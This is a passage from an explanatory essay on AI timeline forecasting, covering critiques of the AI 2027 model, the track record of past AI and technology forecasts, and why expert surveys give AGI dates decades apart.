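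Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic provided the forecasts behind the scenario's timeline. They predicted when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One of their two methods extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate:

1. Decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs.
2. Extend the trend until it reaches that length.
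3. Add a few months for the system to become cheap enough.
4. Shorten the whole wait, because increasingly capable AI will speed up research along the way.

The other method, which the forecasters preferred, started from existing tests and added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. In both methods, a computer drew a random value for each uncertain number from a range they had chosen, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of dates.

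### The choice of curve

The computational physicist titotal published the most thorough criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. It concentrates on step 2, where the forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to growth with shrinking doubling times. But many different curves have shrinking doubling times, and titotal drew two that fitted METR's data closely. By 2030, the time horizon has become infinite on one curve but is still only a few months long on the other.

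A simplified version of the model shows how much the choice of required horizon matters. It uses the forecasters' starting horizon of 15 minutes and the seven-month doubling time METR published in 2025, and leaves out any help from AI along the way. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it needed ten years.

| How the doubling time behaves | Wait for a horizon of 1.5 months | Wait for a horizon of 10 years |
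|---|---|---|
| Stays at seven months | 5.8 years | 9.5 years |
| Shrinks by 10% with each doubling | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. If doubling times stay constant, the higher threshold makes the forecast date nearly four years later, but if they shrink, the difference is only one year. Someone who assumes shrinking doubling times therefore gets an early date almost regardless of what they think a superhuman coder must be able to do.

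titotal found other problems too. The forecasters set the starting horizon to exactly 15 minutes in every simulation, although METR's estimates have wide error bars. They had barely tested the model against past data, and in places their description didn't match the code.

Lifland read the critique before it came out, agreed with parts of it and promised changes. But he and his colleagues defended the general approach. They replied that intelligence analysts and superforecasters also rely on intuitive estimates, and that AGI is harder to model from data than the climate is. They had assumed that doubling times would shrink because of how they thought effective compute translates into longer tasks. They also denied that the model assumed explosive progress, pointing out that superintelligence had not arrived by 2100 in at least a tenth of their simulations.

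This is a fair defence of building such a model, but it doesn't answer the main criticism. The shape of the curve came from the forecasters' judgement, and running thousands of simulations doesn't add evidence for it. nostalgebraist argued that the model gives readers who already doubted a rapid take-off no new reason to believe in one.

In April 2025, the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be missing something and other approaches mostly pointed to later dates.

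In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a new one, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when there will be an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It also has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. When one reader changed this setting so that the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, the forecast moved to 2042, roughly a decade later than with the team's setting. The new model is easier to examine than the old ones, but its results still depend heavily on the same judgement about how the difficulty of each doubling changes.

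### How 2027 became 2034 in the news

When the new model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Readers saw an apparent seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, explains what went wrong.

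AI 2027 had treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. The new model gave 2034 for superintelligence when every input was set to its median. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the website displayed by default, and he generally expects later dates than Kokotajlo. Comparing 2027 with 2034 therefore mixed up different people, milestones and ways of summarising a forecast. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

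The date a model gives at median inputs can be far from its median date. Suppose a project has two independent steps, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each step is one year, so a model with median inputs gives a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take only one year is 36%. There is a 48% chance that exactly one step takes six years, for a total of seven, so the median total is seven years.

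Something similar seems to have happened with Lifland's settings. He said his median for AGI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's output. He chose an earlier date because he thought the model left out important effects, such as AI designing better chips. If he meant the model's median date, that was around the middle of 2036, two years after the date the website displayed for superintelligence, an even more advanced system.

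The team also published its past medians for AGI, which show how far the two forecasters had really moved:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July 2025 change partly to corrections to the model and partly to new evidence about *uplift*, the extra productivity people get from AI. A METR study had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In comments on its later grading of the scenario, the AI Futures Project admits it overestimated uplift in early 2025 because that study hadn't come out yet. The mistake matters because uplift partly determines how much AI speeds up its own development.

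In that February 2026 grading, the team found that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, Observer reports. The same article calls 2027 "that prophesied AGI moment", although no author of *AI 2027* had a median AGI forecast that early when the scenario was published.

The team's mid-year revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), changed the model again and moved the dates slightly earlier, reversing the direction of the previous corrections. By November, Lifland's median for an AI that can take over AI research had moved to 2027.

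### Whether to publish a model that will be wrong

*Contra Alexander's half-defence* argues that Cotra's report probably did harm by leading people who worried about AI to make worse plans. One reader of the post describes handling such uncertainty differently in 2015, when he had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so he refused to name a figure and instead described the paths the market might take and how to respond to each.

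Cotra's report was useful for more than its date because it gave other people something to correct. She stated her figure for algorithmic progress, named the study behind it and admitted how little time she had spent on it. This let nostalgebraist identify the figure as a weakness, and Crox later put better numbers into Davidson's version. The AI 2027 team published its code, about 300 lines, so titotal could show which assumption produced the early dates. Yudkowsky's argument that AI would come before the 2050s may prove better than Cotra's forecast, but it contained no growth rate that anyone could replace when new data came in.

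Forecasters can do some of this work before they publish by running a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change one input at a time and record how far the date moves. Cotra gave readers a version of her model in which they could change the inputs, and she discussed which ones mattered most. But the analysis only covers the values that people try. Someone who varied algorithmic progress between 20% and 70% a year would have found that it mattered, but would have missed the dates that follow from 200%.

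Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential AI forecasting models in this way and compare their predictions with what happens. So far, volunteers have done much of this work; titotal, for example, checked the AI 2027 model in spare time. One reader of *Takeoff speeds update* was puzzled that it had received about a tenth as many forum votes as a recent story about an AI takeover.

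## How accurate have earlier AI and technology forecasts been?

Computer scientists have been predicting dates for AI milestones for about seventy years, so anyone can now check the oldest predictions. The famous early forecasts were far too optimistic. Since 2022, forecasters who were wrong have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Simon, Minsky and the twenty-year habit

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk to operations researchers about the future of computers. He and Allen Newell published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that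 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had forecast. Their forecast about a theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. But a person had come up with the conjecture, and Simon and Newell didn't say what would make a theorem important.

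Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines still could not do this in 1985. The most frequently quoted forecast comes from Life magazine, which reported in November 1970 that Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

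People remember these forecasts because they failed so badly, which makes them a bad sample. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a much larger one, a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The usual explanation is that people are still interested in something twenty years away, but nobody will hold the forecaster to the date.

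AI Impacts later re-examined the same data. Katja Grace reported in 2016 that a spreadsheet error had produced another well-known result of the paper, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts also expected people with early dates to publish them more often than people with late ones. If so, the cluster at 15 to 25 years partly reflects who makes public predictions. The cluster also doesn't show that AI is always twenty years away, because someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 named 2030, and we don't yet know whether that was wrong.

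### Why so few ten-year forecasts can be scored

AI might be unusually hard to predict, so it would help to know how accurate ten-year forecasts have been in general. Muehlhauser (2019) investigated this for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He looked for large collections of old forecasts that had already been scored for accuracy, and commissioned a further study from the researchers whose methods seemed most transparent, but learned little from either.

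Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it included no standard of accuracy. Another from that year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that may or may not cover chess computers. Even a clear forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on how a city is defined, and the researchers' sources gave figures for other years but not for 2000.

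Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can work out their calibration. There is usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with either. For example, a 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 3% or 4% too high. But most of that total was the starting population, so the error in the forecast growth was larger, at around a tenth, which is still good but less impressive. To judge the forecaster's skill, we'd want to know how well a simple extension of the earlier trend would have done.

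Finally, the forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The best evidence since then comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments produced the first superforecasters. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated the chance that each listed country would openly become a nuclear power. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions would break away.

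The study measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a formula that was given the frequency of such changes in advance, but not where they would happen. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with each extra year about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

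So people can sometimes predict events 25 years ahead, and expert knowledge sometimes helps. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge that this biased the results in the forecasters' favor. Only three of the countries on their lists became declared nuclear powers during the period. Because AI changes faster, their results are probably close to the best that an AI forecaster could hope for.

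Two of their findings apply more directly to AI. The first is that people raise their probabilities too little when the period gets longer. If an event has a constant risk that comes to 10% over five years, the risk should be 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than a constant risk implies. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance within five years and 12% within ten is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that it becomes much less likely in the second five years.

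Luck also affects forecasters' scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden shock will embarrass the best forecasters whenever they took it less seriously than other people did.

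### The 2022 tournament

Something like that has since happened with AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores a tournament from 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the institute did the scoring, 38 questions had come due. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

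| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four failures are not independent, because a better model tends to do better on all four. But the forecasts still look poor after allowing for that. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

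The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted. General pessimism about new technology therefore can't explain why these forecasters underestimated AI progress.

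Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the algorithm. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, a forecaster needs a good reason to depart from a trend over two or three years.

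An earlier study, published by Open Philanthropy, found a similar split within AI. It examined predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus, including some from a tournament with prize money. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. They had also overestimated the economic indicators, though by less.

### Milestones that came early

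The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, LEAP, in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose its 339 experts, who give precise forecasts every month. The panel was meant to replace the usual bold claims with forecasts that could be checked, but several of them were out of date almost immediately.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecasters had predicted what looked like eight months of progress beyond the published record, but a model that doubled that record already existed.

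The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts for the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them by the end of 2026, and only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. The set of questions changes, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasts were too low by either score.

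Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his forecasts were higher than most. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Of the five forecasts he reviews, three have stayed within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He thinks his forecast that METR's 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 is on track.

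He says that almost everyone made the same mistake, but at least one group didn't. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected one-year forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
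|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

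They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Months later, Todd gave a lower figure for FrontierMath, even though that forecast was for a date a full year after theirs. So some people did foresee a single year's progress on tests, though they had volunteered because they were already excited or worried about AI.

Even they expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Part of the error again came from an old starting point, since the survey's figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that figure, the fastest growth that many of them expected, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year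 by September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Some of these forecasters may have been too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how the best AI system would rank in a major programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, whereas well-calibrated ranges would have contained the result nine times out of ten. He found the same overconfidence on every question, among both optimists and pessimists.

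### The theorem, again

The largest gap between forecast and result was in mathematics, if the result holds up. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054, according to Todd. The survey's example was a *Millennium Prize Problem*, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

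Mathematicians haven't confirmed this proof, and Todd says this could take several years. Until they do, nobody can call the 2054 forecast wrong, and even then, a median forecast allows for earlier dates. But by October OpenAI had claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems, and they can't all depend on one proof. A researcher whose median was 2054 probably didn't give much weight to this much progress in a single year so early.

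Other forecasters were only slightly closer. Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one, which is an easier test. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers but lack the insight to solve new ones. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

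Simon and Newell expected a machine to produce an important theorem by 1967. Nearly sixty years after that deadline, most AI researchers expected it to take another three decades, which may have been too long.

### Forecasts that were too early

Executives have more often erred on the side of optimism. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had marked five by September. It counts one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks these four as wrong:

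- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- the forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the claim in 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years

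One in five is a dismal score, but I wouldn't read it as a hit rate for AI forecasts.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, names no author, and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. It judged Hinton's prediction by whether the number of radiologists fell. The number in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This increase shows that hospitals still needed to train radiologists, but not whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which Hinton also predicted.

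Todd judges the leaders of AI companies less harshly. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That range allows for a delay of at most a year, but the wait could still be three times as long as they said. Nobody knows whether their five-year forecasts will also slip by one year, or by the same proportion, which would be ten years.

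Forecasters did best on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI's test scores rose without a matching change in GDP, so someone who had looked at only one of these measures might have predicted an economic upheaval by 2026 or concluded that AI had barely improved.

Simon was wrong about machines doing all human work, while the forecasters of 2022 to 2026 were mostly wrong about test scores and revenue. These recent errors are a reason to expect faster progress on tests than those forecasters expected, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, which also depends on how well test scores translate into real work. Forecasters may also have adjusted already. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

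### From one year to ten

The best short-range forecasters have real skill, but that doesn't show we can rely on their ten-year forecasts. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But 300 days is less than a tenth of ten years, and Muehlhauser points out that most questions in the project that identified superforecasters ran for only one to six months.

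Tetlock and colleagues' results offer some support for trusting long-range forecasts from groups with a good short-range record. In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists kept their advantage from five years out to 25, and accuracy fell more slowly than in forecasts about borders, where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Knowledge that helps a group at short range may also help at longer range, at least on subjects that change slowly.

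So far, people's accuracy on short-range AI questions has been a poor guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's scores on the first 38 questions and the risks they expected by 2100. Among the 421 people who made forecasts in early 2025, those who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to AGI.

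Ajeya Cotra's record shows how much a person's skill at short-range and long-range forecasting can differ. She came third of the 421 on short-range forecasts, but her 2020 Biological Anchors report put human-level AI about twenty years later than the same kind of model does now. She had learned a lot in between, so this isn't a fair comparison of her skill at each range, but her short-range score would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the older forecast. Even one-year forecasts of AI are still hard. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which grades a set of predictions from mid-January, reports that the one for METR's 50% time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

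More questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030, giving the first results for forecasts made eight years ahead. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, both groups will score very badly, the superforecasters worse. Otherwise, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both close to perfect, and we will learn almost nothing from this one question about which group understood AI better.

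## Why do experts' AGI dates lie decades apart?

Very few predicted AGI dates have passed, so forecasters who disagree can't yet tell who is right. Their latest medians run from 2027 to 2098. The table also includes older rounds of the AI Impacts survey. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel.

| Date asked | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
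| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2059 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
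| July 2026 | About 1,800 people on Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 people on Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Undated | Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland | AI can take over AI research | 2027 |

The researchers' dates come from Portfolio's list. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recalculated the 2022 date as 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 round. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, and Alexander's come from *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

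Some of the spread arises because forecasting questions define AGI differently. Metaculus's easier question describes a system that passes a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its harder question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car, and its forecast date is four years later.

A harder target doesn't always get a later date. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, while LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. LEAP sets a higher human standard, but its AGI still seems easier to reach overall. Yet LEAP's experts, who had seen 16 more months of rapid progress, gave a date eight years later than the AI researchers who were asked about HLMI.

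LEAP's date would be later still without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Without it, the chance is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% in about 2057. (This is only approximate, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.)

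### Every task, every occupation

The largest gap in the table comes from a single survey. In December 2024, AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but not every occupation until 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Both questions include the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the extra 56 years shouldn't include the time employers need to buy the machines and reorganise.

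AI Impacts has found a gap of more than fifty years in every round for which it has published both dates, and doesn't know why. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who get the occupation question must first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away.
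- The word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, or of adoption in spite of the instruction.

When the researchers named those last jobs in 2023, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, ahead of science and health care. AI has since improved fastest in computing and mathematics.

The gap is just as clear in the raw answers, which Tom Adamczewski re-examined for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Among people asked to state probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that they would be able to do every occupation within 50.

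thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. Few of them probably do. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so nobody had to make the two dates fit together.

If the two questions describe the same event, a fair summary should use both. Adamczewski gave them equal weight and got a median of 2073 from the 2023 answers, compared with 2047 for the task question alone. He also checked 20 academic works that cited the 2023 round. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, of which six gave only the task date and one gave both. The survey's reputation for predicting human-level AI in the 2040s is therefore based on the earlier of two contradictory dates.

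### Naming a year or giving a chance

AI Impacts also asks its timing questions in two formats. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimate the chance that it happens within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given chance of arriving. They typically put a 50% chance 20 years away. Others were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and they typically said 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. AI Impacts had assigned the question format at random, so the format alone doubled the typical wait for a 50% chance. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years for the first group and 34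 for the second. They weighted the two groups equally to get the published date of 2047.

The same thing happened with a job everyone understands. People who estimated probabilities typically gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace shop assistants by 2043. Among people who named years instead, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

One possible cause is that people raise their probabilities too little as the forecast period gets longer, as Tetlock and colleagues found in other long-range forecasts. Experts asked for the chance of AGI by a distant year would then put it too low. But experts asked to name a year may start from a small round number and not move far enough from it, which would make their dates too early. Grace and colleagues don't know which question format gives more accurate forecasts.

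Wording can have much larger effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with "1 in X" odds, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. AGI dates are probably much less sensitive to wording than estimates of tiny probabilities, with which people have little experience.

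### Averaging people who disagree

AI Impacts combines the answers of more than a thousand people into one date. It turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years would have let a few extreme answers outweigh all the others. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so in its 2023 survey the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

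For each year, Adamczewski takes the median of the estimated chances, though he has little confidence that this is better than taking the mean. A made-up panel of three people shows how the two can differ.

| AGI by | Ann | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 5% | 10% | 90% | 35% | 10% |
| 2060 | 20% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2080 | 30% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 95% |

Carla's high estimate raises the mean for 2040, and Ann's low estimate lowers it for 2080. The median ignores how far their estimates are from the middle, so it is below the mean in 2040 and above it in 2080. A journalist could honestly report this panel's chance of AGI by 2040 as either 35% (the mean) or 10% (the median).

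In the real data, as in this example, the two methods gave almost the same 50% date for each question, so Adamczewski's date of 2073 comes mainly from combining tasks with occupations. The choice of method matters much more for later dates. With AI Impacts' method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the mean stays low as long as a sizeable minority thinks FAOL very unlikely.

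Averaging methods also differ in how much very confident answers affect the result. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster's answer drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This is an improvement if people who say 0.1% have good reason to, but not if they are just overconfident. The method also doesn't work with answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which many of the researchers gave.

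### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP asks its panelists to predict the panel's own later opinion, which led to a misunderstanding about its first survey, in 2025. Respondents read a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would later choose it as the best description of the state of AI. The average expert said 23%. The institute's report originally gave this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. After critics including titotal objected, the institute changed the wording to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

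The share of a panel expected to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 can differ greatly from the probability that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid. Suppose every panelist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose that scenario. The average answer is 23%, but everyone is sure that most of the panel will reject it. Now suppose every panelist sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The average is still 23%, but now it is also the probability they assign to the panel judging progress to have been rapid.

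The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The 80% is therefore an ordinary probability. But the date refers to the panel's agreement, which may come later than AGI itself. A panelist who expects AGI in 2047 and thinks the others will need three years to accept it should answer 2050.

### Who answers

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and got responses from about 10%. It analysed the answers of 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. A low response rate does most harm when people's views affect whether they take part. To prevent this, AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague and pays people to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which predates the latest results, defends the 2023 response rate of 15% as normal for such a large survey and notes that another big survey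 of AI researchers got 4%.

For the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 researchers who hadn't replied, and found no sign of a large response bias in the personal details it could check. At about the same time, Toby Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists an almost identical question in a separate survey. Their answers were 2061 and 2065 respectively, very close to the 2016 round's date.

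In the 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Fuller participation from them would have made the survey's forecast date earlier. AI Impacts also found that women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate had a limited effect on the results.

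Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, since these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. But their absence can explain only a small part of the spread. Suppose they make up a tenth of the field, none answered, and all are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2042. Adding them would raise the survey's chance for 2042 from 50% to 55%. If the chance rises as quickly around that date as it did in the 2023 results, the median would move about three years earlier. AI Impacts knows much less about the other researchers who didn't reply, and there are far more of them.

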